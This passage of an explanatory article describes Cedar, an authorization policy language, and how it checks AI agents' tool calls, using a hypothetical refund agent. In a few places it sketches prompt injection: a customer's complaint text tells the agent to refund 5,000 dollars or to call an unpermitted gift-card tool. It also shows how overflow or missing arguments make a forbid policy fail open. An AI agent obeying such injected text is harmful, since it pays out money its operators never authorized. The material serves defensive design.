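# Cedar and formally verified authorization policies for AI agents

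## Authorization, policy languages and tool-using agents

Cedar is an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what in software, and an engine that applies them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed it for ordinary applications and since late 2025 has also used it to decide which actions an AI agent may take. Cedar's developers wrote a mathematical model of the engine and used machine-checked proofs to establish properties of that model. They also kept the language simple enough that a program can prove properties of the rules customers write.

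Authorization means deciding whether a particular user may do a particular thing. Authentication comes first and establishes that users are who they claim to be. According to Cedar's security documentation, Cedar does not authenticate users, so an application has to do that by other means and pass the result to Cedar.

### A support agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop's support staff work through an AI agent. Maya, a support worker, signs in with her company account and types that a customer's kettle arrived broken and the customer should get a refund. The agent consists of a large language model and an ordinary program around it called the orchestrator. The model only produces text, so it cannot move money itself. Some of that text takes the form of a tool call, which names an outside function and gives values for its arguments. The orchestrator reads the tool call and runs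 the function. The shop's refund tool takes two whole-number arguments, `amount`, which is the price of the goods in dollars, and `fee`, which is the delivery fee the shop pays back. The customer receives the sum.

The people who run the shop want only support workers to issue refunds, up to 500 dollars including the delivery fee. Their intent is what they want to allow and deny, whether or not anyone has written it down. Something has to enforce that intent after Maya's sentence and before any money reaches the customer's bank account.

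A programmer could put the check in the refund tool's own code, as an `if` statement that compares the total with the limit. Many applications work this way. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains the drawbacks using a hypothetical to-do-list application, TinyTodo. Before returning a list, TinyTodo's code uses four nested tests to check whether the user is an administrator, owns the list, or is one of its readers or editors. Dropping one "not" or nesting a test wrongly changes who can see the list, and mistakes of this kind account for four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023. An auditor has to read the program to find out whether editors can do everything that readers can. Adding a new type of user requires edits in several places. In the shop, the 500-dollar limit would also have to go into the store-credit and voucher tools, and someone would have to remember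 to update all three when it changed.

Or the shop could put the rule in the prompt, the instructions that the language model reads before it sees Maya's request. This is easy, and a good model will mostly comply. But the model may misread the rule even when nobody is attacking it. For example, it may decide differently on different days whether the delivery fee counts towards the 500 dollars. AWS's documentation page *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives misread business rules as a reason for a boundary outside the agent.

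A worse problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model is supposed to treat as information. A customer might write in the complaint form that head office has lifted the limit for this order and that the agent should refund 5,000 dollars. The model receives the shop's rules, Maya's request and the customer's text as one sequence of tokens, and language models do not reliably separate commands from data. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* therefore recommends treating the model as untrusted for security purposes and putting the control at the point where its output turns into action. AWS has a service to sell here, but the argument holds regardless, because a check on the finished tool call works even if the model ignores the rules in its prompt.

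But that argument supports the `if` statement just as well, because injected text can't change how a line of Python compares two numbers. AWS grants that hard-coded checks are more robust than prompts, but says they become hard to audit and manage when scattered across many tools. The case for a separate policy language therefore rests on people being able to read, change and analyse the rules, since any check outside the model provides resistance to prompt injection.

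The shop could instead script every step the agent takes, which would remove most of the reason to use a language model, or have a person approve every refund. AWS expects there will always be a place for human approval but warns that people who approve requests all day stop looking closely.

### Moving the rules into policies

Cedar belongs to an alternative approach that Cutler and colleagues call "policies as code." The developer replaces the nested tests with a single call to an authorization engine and keeps the rules separately, in a small language made for the purpose. The shop can then change its refund limit without changing the refund tool. In Cedar, a policy is one rule that permits or forbids something, and a policy set is all the policies that the engine consults together. For an agent, the call to the engine can be made by a gateway, a service between the agent and its tools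 that checks each tool call before passing it on.

The engine receives a request, which Cedar's documentation phrases as the question "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?"

| Part of the request | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | who is asking | Maya, the signed-in support worker |
| Action | what she wants to do | call the refund tool |
| Resource | what the action applies to | the gateway in front of the shop's tools |
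| Context | other facts about this request | `amount` and `fee` |

In a web shop without an agent, the natural resource for a refund request would be the order. Systems that check agents' tool calls tend to use coarser resources. In AWS's examples the resource is a gateway, and Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, maps every call to one fixed resource. The details of the refund must then be passed as context.

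Maya's identity and role come from a token that the sign-in service issued, and the language model cannot alter it. The values of `amount` and `fee` come from the model, so a policy can limit them but cannot ensure that they are correct. If the model requests a refund of 400 dollars on a 40-dollar kettle, a rule that allows at most 500 lets it through. To catch the error, the shop would have to supply the price from its own records so that a policy could compare it with the requested amount.

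Here is a policy that someone at the shop might write as a first attempt:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

A Cedar policy can allow any member of the support team to call the refund tool, on any resource, when the amount is at most 500. By design, even people who have never programmed can roughly follow such a policy.

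Policy authors distinguish three styles of rule. Role-based rules attach permissions to a role or group, so Maya may issue refunds because she belongs to the support team. Attribute-based rules compare properties of the people and things involved. For example, a rule might let workers refund only orders from the sales region recorded in their own profile. Relationship-based rules depend on a link between the user and the resource, such as Maya's assignment to a customer's case. The styles overlap, and Cutler and colleagues show that Cedar can express all three, storing relationships as attributes that point to groups of users.

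Whatever the style, the usual advice is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions the task requires. This matters more for an agent than for a person. Maya may have the right to change a customer's bank details, but she would notice something was wrong if a complaint form contained an instruction to do it. The agent might not, so a shop that gives it all of Maya's rights could let anyone who can get text to the model use them.

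A policy language need not be small. Rego, a popular one, builds on the logic-programming language Datalog, while OpenFGA specialises in relationship-based rules. According to Cutler and colleagues, the more a language can express, the harder it is to run quickly, rule out errors in advance and reason about automatically. Cedar omits general loops and side effects to make all three easier. On randomly generated inputs for three example applications, its engine ran 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego, though Cedar's developers made these measurements themselves. For an agent, the difference in speed probably matters little, since a language model takes far longer to produce a tool call than any of these engines takes to check it. The ability to reason about the rules matters more, and it depends on formal verification.

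### What it means to prove a program correct

Testing checks a program on some inputs, while formal verification aims to cover all of them. Someone writes a precise and usually much simpler version of the program, called a model (not a language model), states a property the model should have, and produces a proof of that property that a machine checks. The refund tool alone takes two whole-number arguments, which allow more combinations than any test run could cover. A proof can cover them all in a few lines, just as a schoolbook proof about triangles does not check each triangle.

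Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes code and states what must always hold, and the verifier tries to prove it automatically. Amazon Science's *How we built Cedar with automated reasoning and differential testing* demonstrates this on a deliberately broken authorizer, the component that combines the results of all policies into Allow or Deny. The broken version returns Deny if any forbid policy applies to the request, and Allow otherwise. The developers then state that whenever the answer is Allow, at least one permit policy must have applied, and Dafny reports that this condition might not hold.

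Suppose the shop's agent calls a gift-card tool that no policy mentions. No forbid policy applies, so the broken authorizer allows the call. A test suite would miss this fault if every sample request matched a permit policy. The corrected version returns Allow only if no forbid policy applies and at least one permit policy does, and Dafny proves the property without further help.

Lean is also a programming language, and it is a proof assistant in which a person supplies the steps of a proof and the software checks them. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013 while at Microsoft, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. To prove that one applicable forbid policy always leads to Deny, a person assumes that such a policy exists, unfolds the definition of the authorizer and simplifies the result with an auxiliary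 theorem. Lean takes more work than Dafny when Dafny succeeds, but a small piece of software, the kernel, checks every Lean proof. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, people therefore need to trust only the kernel, not the person who wrote the proof or the libraries that person used.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula over data such as numbers, strings and sets and determines whether any values make it true. Suppose the shop rewrites its policies and wants to know whether it has changed anything by accident. Software translates the old and new policy sets into one formula, which is true exactly when one set allows a request and the other denies it. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe such a request, which the shop can inspect. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the two policy sets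 are equivalent, as *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains.

Cedar's developers used Dafny and later Lean to prove properties of Cedar itself, once for all customers. The SMT solver proves properties of one customer's policies and has to run again whenever those policies change. Customers run a separate engine written in Rust, which the developers test against the Lean model on millions of random inputs.

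### From research project to agent gateway

Cedar began as a research project at AWS. Phil Estes, a principal engineer there, told The Stack that the company's research scientists wanted a policy system they could prove things about mathematically, and a separate engine that people could plug into their own applications. The name became public on 28 November 2022, when AWS (2022) announced a preview of Amazon Verified Permissions, a paid service that stores an application's policies and answers its authorization requests. AWS released the language and engine as open source under the Apache 2.0 licence on 10 May 2023 (AWS, *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control*, 2023). Verified Permissions left preview on 13 June 2023 (AWS, 2023).

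At that point the proofs were in Dafny. By 2024 the developers had rebuilt them in Lean, which was better suited to proofs about the language as a whole, according to a proposal in Cedar's design documents.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, accepted Cedar on 8 October 2025 at Sandbox, its level for early-stage projects. Cedar was already more widely used than that level suggests. AWS lists Cloudflare, MongoDB and StrongDM among the adopters and maintainers in *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project*, and says it intends to move the project to higher CNCF levels. The Linux Foundation now owns the Cedar trademark.

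On 2 December 2025, AWS previewed Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Policy checks agents' tool calls against Cedar policies at a gateway, and it became generally available on 3 March 2026. Customers can write the policies in Cedar or, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), describe them in ordinary English and have the service convert the description.

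### Applying the wrong rules correctly

The shop's first policy caps `amount` at 500 but does not mention `fee`. If an injected instruction leads the model to request an `amount` of 500 and a `fee` of 5,000, the condition holds, the engine returns Allow, and the customer receives 5,500 dollars. The authorizer worked correctly, since the request matched a permit policy and no forbid policy applied, and every theorem about it still holds. The policy is too permissive because it allows at least one request that the shop would want to deny.

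Cedar's security documentation makes Cedar responsible for evaluating policies correctly and its users responsible for writing policies that implement what they mean. AWS's blog post on agents makes a stronger claim, describing "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". An SMT solver could show that the policy above lets a total of 5,500 dollars through, but only if somebody thought to check the total, and that person would probably have included the fee in the policy already.

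The division of labour also assumes that a user writes the policies. If a language model drafts them from an English sentence, it may share the weaknesses of the agent they are meant to restrain. How useful a formally verified engine is to the shop then depends on how well anyone can check a policy against the user's intent, and that sentence may be the only record of the intent.

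## How Cedar reaches a decision

The shop's first policy capped the price of the goods and ignored the delivery fee. Someone at the shop repairs this by adding a policy that blocks any refund whose total exceeds 500 dollars. The original policy stays, with "at most 500" changed to "under 500":

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

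forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount + context.input.fee > 500 };
```

### The parts of a policy

Every Cedar policy starts with its effect, either `permit` or `forbid`. The scope follows in parentheses, with one slot each for the principal, the action and the resource. Cedar requires all three slots, but a slot that holds only its own name, such as `resource` in both of the shop's policies, matches anything. `==` narrows a slot to one entity, and `in` narrows it to a group. Optional conditions follow the scope. A `when` condition has to be true for the policy to take effect, and an `unless` condition has to be false. Conditions can also read the request's context. In the shop, `context.input` holds the arguments of the tool call, as it does in Strands Agents.

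AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that Cedar separates scope from conditions to make policies easier to read. Role-based rules go in the scope and attribute-based rules go in the conditions, so readers can quickly see which kind a policy contains. The shop's permit contains both, since it depends on Maya's team and on the size of the refund. The forbid names no principal, so it caps refunds for everyone, including people who don't yet have permission to make them.

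To evaluate a policy, Cedar tests the scope first. If the request fails any slot, the policy's result is false. If it passes all three, Cedar evaluates the conditions in the order in which the author wrote them. Cutler and colleagues define this formally by turning the whole policy into one expression, which joins the parts with "and" and negates every `unless` condition. The shop's forbid becomes:

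```
true && action == Action::"refund" && true
  && (context.input.amount + context.input.fee > 500)
```

The two occurrences of `true` stand for the slots that the author left open. A policy is satisfied when its expression comes out true.

### Entities and groups

Principals, actions and resources are entities. A policy refers to an entity by its type and an identifier, as in `User::"maya"`. The application supplies the entity store, which records each entity's attributes and parents. Suppose Maya's parent is `Team::"returns"`, and that team's parent is `Team::"support"`. The test `principal in Team::"support"` is then true for Maya, because `in` follows any number of parent links. An entity also counts as being in itself. Parent links cannot form a cycle, so the shop cannot also put the support team inside the returns team.

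Actions can belong to groups too. The shop could put its refund, store-credit and voucher tools into a group called `Action::"pay_out"` and write `action in Action::"pay_out"` in the forbid policy. That single policy would then apply the 500-dollar limit to all three tools, provided each tool names its arguments `amount` and `fee`.

Cedar cannot check whether the entity store is correct, and it tolerates missing data. If the store has no entry for an entity, `in` normally returns false without an error. Cutler and colleagues chose this so that applications would need to supply less data. When missing data stops a permit from matching, the request is refused, and somebody will probably report it. Missing data can do more harm when it stops a forbid from matching, because Cedar may then allow a request it should refuse. Suppose the shop also forbids refunds by `Team::"trainees"`. If a trainee's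 data included the support team but left out the trainee team, the permit would match, the forbid would not, and Cedar would allow the refund without an error. A misspelt type also produces no error. If an author writes `Uzer` for `User`, as in an example from Cedar's documentation on validation, the comparison is always false.

A policy can also allow an action on the wrong type of resource. *Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (One Cloud Please, 2023) describes a policy that lets people redeem any resource whose `active` attribute is true. The writer intended it for tickets, but users also had an `active` attribute, so Alice could redeem herself by sending a request that named `User::"alice"` as the resource. Cedar 3.0.0, released in December 2023, added a test for a resource's type. According to Cedar's design documents, policy writers can now put `resource is Ticket` in the scope.

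### Allow or Deny

The authorizer combines the policies' results by a fixed rule. If any forbid policy is satisfied, it returns Deny. Otherwise, it returns Allow if at least one permit policy is satisfied, and Deny if no policy is satisfied.

Suppose Maya's agent requests a refund with an `amount` of 300 and a `fee` of 20. The permit's scope matches because Maya is in the support team and the action is `refund`. Its condition is true because 300 is under 500. The forbid's scope also matches, but its condition is false because the total is 320. The authorizer returns Allow because one permit is satisfied and no forbid is.

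Next the agent requests an `amount` of 400 and a `fee` of 200. The permit is satisfied again, because 400 is under 500 and the permit doesn't check the fee. The total is 600, so the forbid is satisfied too. The authorizer returns Deny, because a satisfied forbid overrides any number of satisfied permits.

Then an instruction hidden in a customer's complaint leads the agent to call the shop's gift-card tool. Both policies require the action `refund`, so both evaluate to false and the authorizer returns Deny, even if nobody at the shop foresaw that the agent might try to issue a gift card.

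The authorizer returns diagnostics with its decision, including a list of the policies that determined it. For the 600-dollar refund, the list contains the forbid policy. For the gift card, it is empty. The shop can therefore distinguish explicitly forbidden calls from calls that no policy permitted, which may simply mean that a policy is missing.

Denying by default can also block a refund that the shop's own limit allows. A refund of exactly 500 dollars with no fee fails the permit, which requires an amount under 500, and doesn't satisfy the forbid either, so the authorizer returns Deny. The error is that the permit uses `<` instead of `<=`. It annoys a customer but doesn't cost the shop money.

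Cedar's documentation gives readability as the reason for the rule. Only permits grant access, so a reader has to understand the policies that exist but not worry about what they leave out. Adding permits later doesn't change what a forbid means. However, no permit can make an exception to a forbid. If the shop wants to let managers refund up to 2,000 dollars, a new permit for managers has no effect until someone also writes an exception into the forbid.

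Cedar took these rules from IAM, the system that controls access to AWS's cloud services. Rego has no built-in concept of allow or deny, according to Cutler and colleagues, so each policy author has to decide how results combine, and later readers have to work out that choice.

### Order and the selection of relevant policies

The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. Each policy's result depends only on the request and the entity store, and the authorizer checks only whether any forbid and any permit came out true. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so moving a rule can open a port. People at the shop can add a policy anywhere in the set without studying the ones above it. AWS points out that an engine can also evaluate several policies at once.

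An application with thousands of policies would waste time evaluating all of them for every request. Cedar's scopes make it possible to pick out only the relevant ones, a technique the developers call slicing. Cutler and colleagues file each policy under the principal and resource named in its scope, with "Any" where the scope names none. The shop's permit goes under (support team, Any) and its forbid under (Any, Any).

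When Maya's request arrives, the engine lists everything that could match her: Maya, the returns team, the support team and Any. It does the same for the resource, listing the shop's gateway and Any. These lists combine into eight pairs, and the engine fetches only the policies filed under those pairs. It never fetches policies for `Team::"warehouse"`, however many there are. Maya's request would fail their scopes anyway, so skipping them cannot change the decision, which the developers have proved for their model. The pairs don't include the action, so the engine does fetch a policy that lets the support team look up orders, which then evaluates to false for this request.

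Cutler and colleagues measured the benefit of slicing on two applications modelled on Google Drive and GitHub. They granted each permission with a template, a policy with blanks for the principal and the resource, and filled in the blanks for about 5 percent of all possible pairs. Slicing the many resulting policies made authorization 10 to 18 times faster on average. But compared with a design that used a few general policies, the template design with slicing was only about 18 percent faster in the GitHub example and about 94 percent slower in the Google Drive example. An application that keeps its permissions in the entity store may not need slicing.

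Slicing also does little for policies with open scopes. The shop's forbid policy names neither a principal nor a resource, so the engine must fetch it for every request. Cedar's *Best practice* page on the scope therefore recommends naming both a principal and a resource there whenever possible, and warns against one large policy that lists its principals and resources in a `when` clause. The shop has only two policies, so it can ignore this advice.

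Cedar was tens of times faster than OpenFGA and Rego in a 2024 benchmark. In the benchmark's Google Drive example, Cedar's median time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds as the number of entities of each type grew from 5 to 50, while Rego's rose from 76 to 676. The benchmark used Cedar 3.0.1 and kept all data in memory. OpenFGA's developers had built its in-memory mode mainly for debugging and had not optimised it.

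### What the language leaves out

Cedar has no general loops. A condition can check whether a set contains some value, but it cannot go through the items of an order and add up their prices. The shop's own software would have to compute the total and pass it in. The lack of general loops means that every policy finishes evaluating. Evaluation time usually grows in proportion to the size of the input, but with certain set operations it can grow, at worst, with the square of that size. A policy can still be very long, so Cedar's security documentation advises services that accept policies from strangers to limit policy length.

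Policies also have no side effects, meaning that evaluating one changes nothing outside the calculation. A policy cannot read a file, contact another computer or alter an attribute. Cedar keeps no state between decisions, so the authorizer has no record that Maya's agent made twenty refunds this morning. A rule such as "at most three refunds a day" works only if the application counts the refunds and gives Cedar the number.

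Cedar's arithmetic is limited too. Policies can add and subtract whole numbers, and at the time of the 2024 paper they could multiply only by a constant. A later proposal in Cedar's design documents would let them multiply any two whole-number expressions, for example to compute a price from a unit cost and a quantity. Multiplying two large numbers easily produces a result too large for the computer to store. Addition, which the shop's forbid uses, can do the same.

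### When a policy fails

Sometimes a condition has no answer because it refers to an attribute that the request lacks, or compares a string with a number. Cedar then stops evaluating the policy, and the policy's result is an error. Cutler and colleagues decided against returning a special "null" value for a missing attribute, as some languages do, because null has caused so many bugs elsewhere. Only conditions can cause errors, since the tests in the scope always come out true or false.

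The authorizer then skips the policy, as if the shop had never written it. Skipping a permit is safe, because one fewer permit can only turn an Allow into a Deny, but it can block legitimate users. *One Cloud Please* gives the example of a policy that lets users log in either from the company's primary site or with a special emergency account. In the policy, the attribute that marks the emergency account is misspelt. When people log in from the primary site, Cedar never evaluates the misspelt part, because the other half of the "or" is already true. The error appears only in an emergency, when the policy fails and the account cannot log in.

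Skipping a forbid policy can allow a request that the policy would have blocked. Suppose the agent requests a refund with an `amount` of 1 and a `fee` of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest whole number that Cedar's 64-bit integer type can hold.

1. The permit's scope matches and its condition is true, because 1 is under 500.
2. The forbid's scope matches, so Cedar adds 1 to the fee. The sum is one more than the largest whole number, and the addition fails with an overflow error.
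3. The authorizer skips the forbid.
4. One permit is satisfied and no forbid is, so the authorizer returns Allow.

A request for a fee of 201 dollars with an amount of 300 gets Deny, but a request for nine quintillion gets Allow because the sum overflows and the forbid fails. This behaviour is documented, and Cedar's page on data types warns that an overflow may cause a forbid to "unexpectedly fail to block access". In many programming languages, the sum would wrap round to a large negative number, which is below 500, so the forbid would be false and the call would go through without an error. Cedar also allows the call, but lists the failed forbid in its diagnostics.

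A payment provider would presumably reject the nine quintillion dollars, but more ordinary errors can do damage. Suppose the refund tool adds a standard delivery fee of 20 dollars whenever a call omits `fee`, and the agent requests a refund of 490 dollars without one. The forbid policy fails because it refers to the missing argument, the permit policy allows the call, and the customer receives 510 dollars. *One Cloud Please* reports the same problem in a policy that forbids connections to an administrators' endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application sends that value only when it is true, so the forbid policy fails for every connection from outside the administrators' network, and a general permit policy lets the connection through.

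### Why skip?

Cedar's designers considered returning Deny whenever any policy produces an error. According to Cedar's documentation, they decided against it because an application could run well with 100 policies and then refuse every request once a 101st policy with an error is added. They also wanted to leave the choice to the application, which can read the diagnostics and overrule the decision.

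The argument for skipping faulty policies is strongest where many people write policies. AWS describes a photo-sharing service that generates a policy each time a user shares an album. If Cedar did not skip faulty policies, an error in the policy for one album could block every user. But the designers know that skipping can be dangerous. In 2023 they considered banning stray spaces inside entity names, which are confusing, but rejected the idea, partly because an existing forbid policy that contained such a space would start to fail and "the system could fail open".

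The case for skipping is weak for the shop. It has only two policies, and if the refund agent stops for an hour, Maya can issue refunds by hand. The 101st-policy problem concerns errors that occur on every request, whereas the overflow occurs only on a call with absurd arguments, and refusing that call would not hurt the shop. *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0* (Olivier, 2026) announced a strict mode for Cerbos, another authorization engine, that turns errors in conditions into denials.

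### Writing a forbid that does not fail

An application that calls Cedar directly can treat an Allow as a Deny whenever the diagnostics contain an error. A narrower version does this only if a forbid policy fails, so an error in one permit doesn't block a request that another permit allows. Both versions protect against unanticipated errors, but only if a programmer remembers to write the check.

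Policy authors can also prevent the errors. If the shop declares its tools' arguments in a schema, the validator rejects a policy that reads an optional argument without first checking that it is present. The validator does not catch the overflow, because that depends on the values in the request. According to Cedar's documentation on operators, valid policies avoid "most kinds of evaluation error", and a copy of it on Context7 includes a subtraction that overflows and still validates. Automatic analysis with an SMT solver can find the overflow.

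A policy author can avoid the error by using `has` to check that an argument is present, but the effect on a `forbid` rule depends on whether the check is in a `when` or an `unless` clause. With `when { context.input has fee && ... }`, a missing fee makes the condition false, so the rule doesn't apply. With `unless { context.input has fee && ... }`, a missing fee makes the exception false, so the rule applies and blocks the call.

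The same approach solves the overflow:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input.amount >= 0 && context.input.amount <= 500 &&
  context.input.fee >= 0 && context.input.fee <= 500 &&
  context.input.amount + context.input.fee <= 500
};
```

Cedar evaluates conditions joined by "and" from left to right and stops at the first false one. With an amount of 1 and the largest possible fee, it stops at `context.input.fee <= 500` and never attempts the addition. The exception is false, so the forbid applies and the authorizer returns Deny. Cedar reaches the addition only when both numbers are between 0 and 500, so their sum cannot overflow. The tests against 0 are necessary because adding two very large negative numbers would also overflow.

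The shop could instead drop the forbid and write `context.input.amount + context.input.fee <= 500` as the permit's condition. This is shorter, and an evaluation error in it can only cause a refusal. If the sum overflowed, for example, Cedar would skip the permit and return Deny. But the limit would apply only to the people that permit covers. If someone later added a permit for the finance team and forgot the limit, no forbid would enforce it.

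## What has been proved about Cedar

Cedar's rule for combining policies takes only a few lines of Lean, the proof assistant in which its developers wrote their model. Slightly simplified, the definition that Shah gives in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* reads:

```
def isAuthorized request store policySet :=
  let forbids := satisfiedPolicies .forbid policySet request store
  let permits := satisfiedPolicies .permit policySet request store
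  if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty
  then (Allow, permits)
  else (Deny, forbids)
```

`satisfiedPolicies` runs the evaluator on every policy with the given effect and keeps those that evaluate to true. For the shop's 600-dollar refund, `permits` contains the permit and `forbids` contains the forbid. The `if` line gives Allow only when `forbids` is empty and `permits` is not, so the refund gets Deny. The second part of the result lists the policies that determined the decision.

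Disselkoen and colleagues list seven properties that they proved in Lean. One concerns the validator, the type checker that tests policies against a schema before use. These are the other six:

| Theorem | Statement | What it rules out in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid overrides permit | If any forbid policy evaluates to true, the decision is Deny. | Some combination of permits outweighs the 500-dollar limit. |
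| Default deny | If no permit policy evaluates to true, the decision is Deny. | The gift-card call goes through because nobody wrote a rule against it. |
| Explicit allow | If the decision is Allow, some permit policy evaluated to true. | A refund goes through and no rule accounts for it. |
| Order independence | Reordering or duplicating policies does not change the decision. | The limit stops working because someone moved it or pasted it twice. |
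| Sound slicing | If the engine leaves a policy out when it selects the relevant ones, that policy cannot evaluate to true for the request. | The engine saves time by skipping a forbid that applied. |
| Termination | Every function in the model finishes on every input. | A strange policy makes the engine hang. |

### Why a forbid always wins

The proof that a forbid overrides any permit starts with an arbitrary policy set, request and entity store, and the assumption that at least one forbid in the set evaluates to true.

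1. `satisfiedPolicies` collects every forbid that evaluates to true, so `forbids` contains at least this one.
2. `forbids.isEmpty` is therefore false.
3. "False and anything" is false, so the `if` condition fails, whatever `permits` contains.
4. The function takes the `else` branch and returns Deny.

The argument does not depend on what the policies are about or how many permits there are, so it covers every policy set.

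Default deny and explicit allow are equivalent because the only possible decisions are Allow and Deny. Order independence holds because the `if` line tests only whether each collection is empty.

An authorizer that denied every request would also satisfy all six statements in the table, because none of them requires that any request be allowed. Such an authorizer would never let Maya issue a refund. The definition does require Allow in some cases, because its `then` branch returns Allow whenever at least one permit and no forbid evaluates to true. Disselkoen and colleagues accordingly treat the theorems as a complement to the definition.

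The theorems about decisions also cover only policies that evaluate to true. If evaluating a policy returns an error, `satisfiedPolicies` leaves that policy out. When a fee is so large that the arithmetic in the shop's forbid policy overflows, `forbids` is empty and `permits` is not, so the model returns Allow without violating any theorem.

### Skipped policies, missing data and endless loops

Cutler and colleagues state the slicing theorem for single policies. Disselkoen and colleagues state it for decisions, where the selected policies produce the same decision as the full set. The second version follows from the first because a policy that cannot evaluate to true for a request would never have entered `forbids` or `permits`, so leaving it out changes neither. The theorem takes the entity store as given, so it does not help when the store fails to record that a user is a trainee.

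The developers have since proved a similar result for partial authorization, in which the engine receives only some of the request or the entity data. According to Cedar's Lean documentation, if partial authorization returns a decision, authorization with the complete data returns the same one. This holds when the partial and complete data are consistent and fit the schema. For example, if the only permit for refunds requires membership of the support team, the engine could return Deny for a warehouse worker using the shop's agent before anyone has named an amount. The theorem guarantees that no amount would have changed the decision.

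Termination is unusual among the theorems because Lean requires it. Lean accepts a recursive function, one that calls itself, only with a proof that the calls eventually stop. This took extra work because a Cedar value can be a set that contains other sets, and Lean's standard set type does not allow a definition that refers to itself in this way. The developers wrote their own set type, which Shah describes as a sorted list without duplicates, and proved that each operation on it preserves this form.

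When the developers tried to prove that the validator always finishes, they found a fault that could keep it from finishing. Disselkoen and colleagues say random testing had missed the fault because it was extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered it. A proof that a function terminates does not limit how long the function can take.

### What the validator checks

These results protect the shop only if its forbid evaluates to true or false when the agent requests a refund. The validator makes failures much rarer. It needs a schema, which declares the entity types, the actions and the inputs. The shop's schema might look like this:

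```
entity Team in [Team];
entity User in [Team];
entity Gateway;

action refund appliesTo {
  principal: [User], resource: [Gateway],
  context: { input: { amount: Long, fee?: Long } }
};
action lookup_order appliesTo {
  principal: [User], resource: [Gateway],
  context: { input: { order: String } }
};
```

`Long` is Cedar's 64-bit integer type, and the question mark makes `fee` optional. Users can belong to teams, and teams can belong to other teams.

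The validator checks each policy once for every combination of principal type, action and resource type that the schema allows. Cutler and colleagues call such a combination, along with the type of its context, a request environment. The shop has two, because a user can call either `refund` or `lookup_order` on a gateway. If overnight jobs had their own entity type and could also issue refunds, there would be a third. For each environment, the validator turns the policy into one expression, replaces `action` with that environment's action, and works out the expression's type. The policy is valid if the expression has a Boolean type in every environment.

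A single general check would be quicker but would raise false alarms. The shop's permit reads `context.input.amount`, which a `lookup_order` request does not have. The permit already includes `action == Action::"refund"`, which limits it to refunds, and the validator has to account for that condition.

It does so by giving true and false their own types. An ordinary type system gives every comparison the type `Bool`, which means it could be either true or false. Cedar's adds the types `True` and `False` for expressions whose result is certain before any request arrives. In the `lookup_order` environment, the permit's action test becomes `Action::"lookup_order" == Action::"refund"`. These are different entities, so the test has type `False`. Evaluation would stop there, so the validator ignores everything after the test, including the reference to `amount`.

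The validator can use the same types to detect a policy that never applies. If the schema did not allow users to belong to teams, `principal in Team::"support"` would have type `False` in both environments, and the validator could warn that the permit will never match any request. This mistake is otherwise hard to notice because evaluation produces no error. The validator also rejects misspelt entity types such as `Uzer`, which the evaluator accepts.

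### One rejected policy and one accepted

The shop's forbid has the condition `context.input.amount + context.input.fee > 500`. In the `refund` environment, the action test compares `Action::"refund"` with itself and has type `True`, so the validator goes on to check the condition. The `amount` field is a required whole number, but `fee` is optional and the policy doesn't check that it is present, so the validator rejects the policy. Otherwise, a call that omits `fee` could lead to the 510-dollar refund, because the forbid would fail with an error and Cedar would skip it.

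The validator accepts this version:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input has fee &&
  context.input.amount + context.input.fee <= 500
};
```

To accept the policy, the validator has to use the result of the test `context.input has fee` when it checks the rest of the condition. It assigns each expression a type and a set of capabilities, which are the optional attributes that must be present if the expression is true. The test has type `Bool` and the capability `context.input.fee`. The evaluator reaches the right-hand side of an "and" only if the left-hand side is true, so the validator checks the right-hand side with the left-hand side's capabilities available. Reading `fee` is therefore allowed, the sum is a whole number, the comparison is a `Bool`, and the policy type-checks.

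Cutler and colleagues combine capabilities in longer conditions by treating `a && b` as "if `a` then `b`, else `false`". Normally the validator keeps only the capabilities that both branches guarantee, because either branch might run. But capabilities describe what holds when an expression is true, and the `false` in the "else" branch never is, so the type system can safely give it any capabilities. A capability from a test at the start of a chain of "and"s therefore lasts to the end of the chain. After an "or" such as `context.input has fee || context.input.amount == 0`, the fee may still be missing, so the validator does not allow the policy to read it.

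The validator can also reject a policy that would never cause an evaluation error. For example, the condition `!(context.input has fee) || context.input.fee <= 20` means that the fee is either absent or at most 20 dollars. The evaluator reads `fee` only when it is present. But under the typing rules, `!(context.input has fee)` being false does not establish that `fee` is present, so the validator rejects the condition. The equivalent `if context.input has fee then context.input.fee <= 20 else true` passes.

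The validator rejects some policies that would run without error. For example, comparing `amount` with the string `"500"` returns false at run time, but the validator rejects the comparison because a whole number can never equal a string, so the policy's author has probably made a mistake.

### What validation soundness guarantees

The seventh theorem, validation soundness, connects the validator to the evaluator. In the version in Cedar's Lean documentation, it has four premises:

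- The schema is well formed.
- The validator accepts the policies under that schema.
- The request fits the schema.
- The entity store fits the schema.

If all four hold, each policy evaluates to true or false, or fails with one of three kinds of error. Cedar's documentation for the type checker names them:

- **`entityDoesNotExist`**: A policy reads an attribute of an entity that is missing from the store, such as the sales region of a user who joined this morning.
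- **`extensionError`**: A function on one of Cedar's special types, such as decimal numbers or dates, cannot handle the value it receives.
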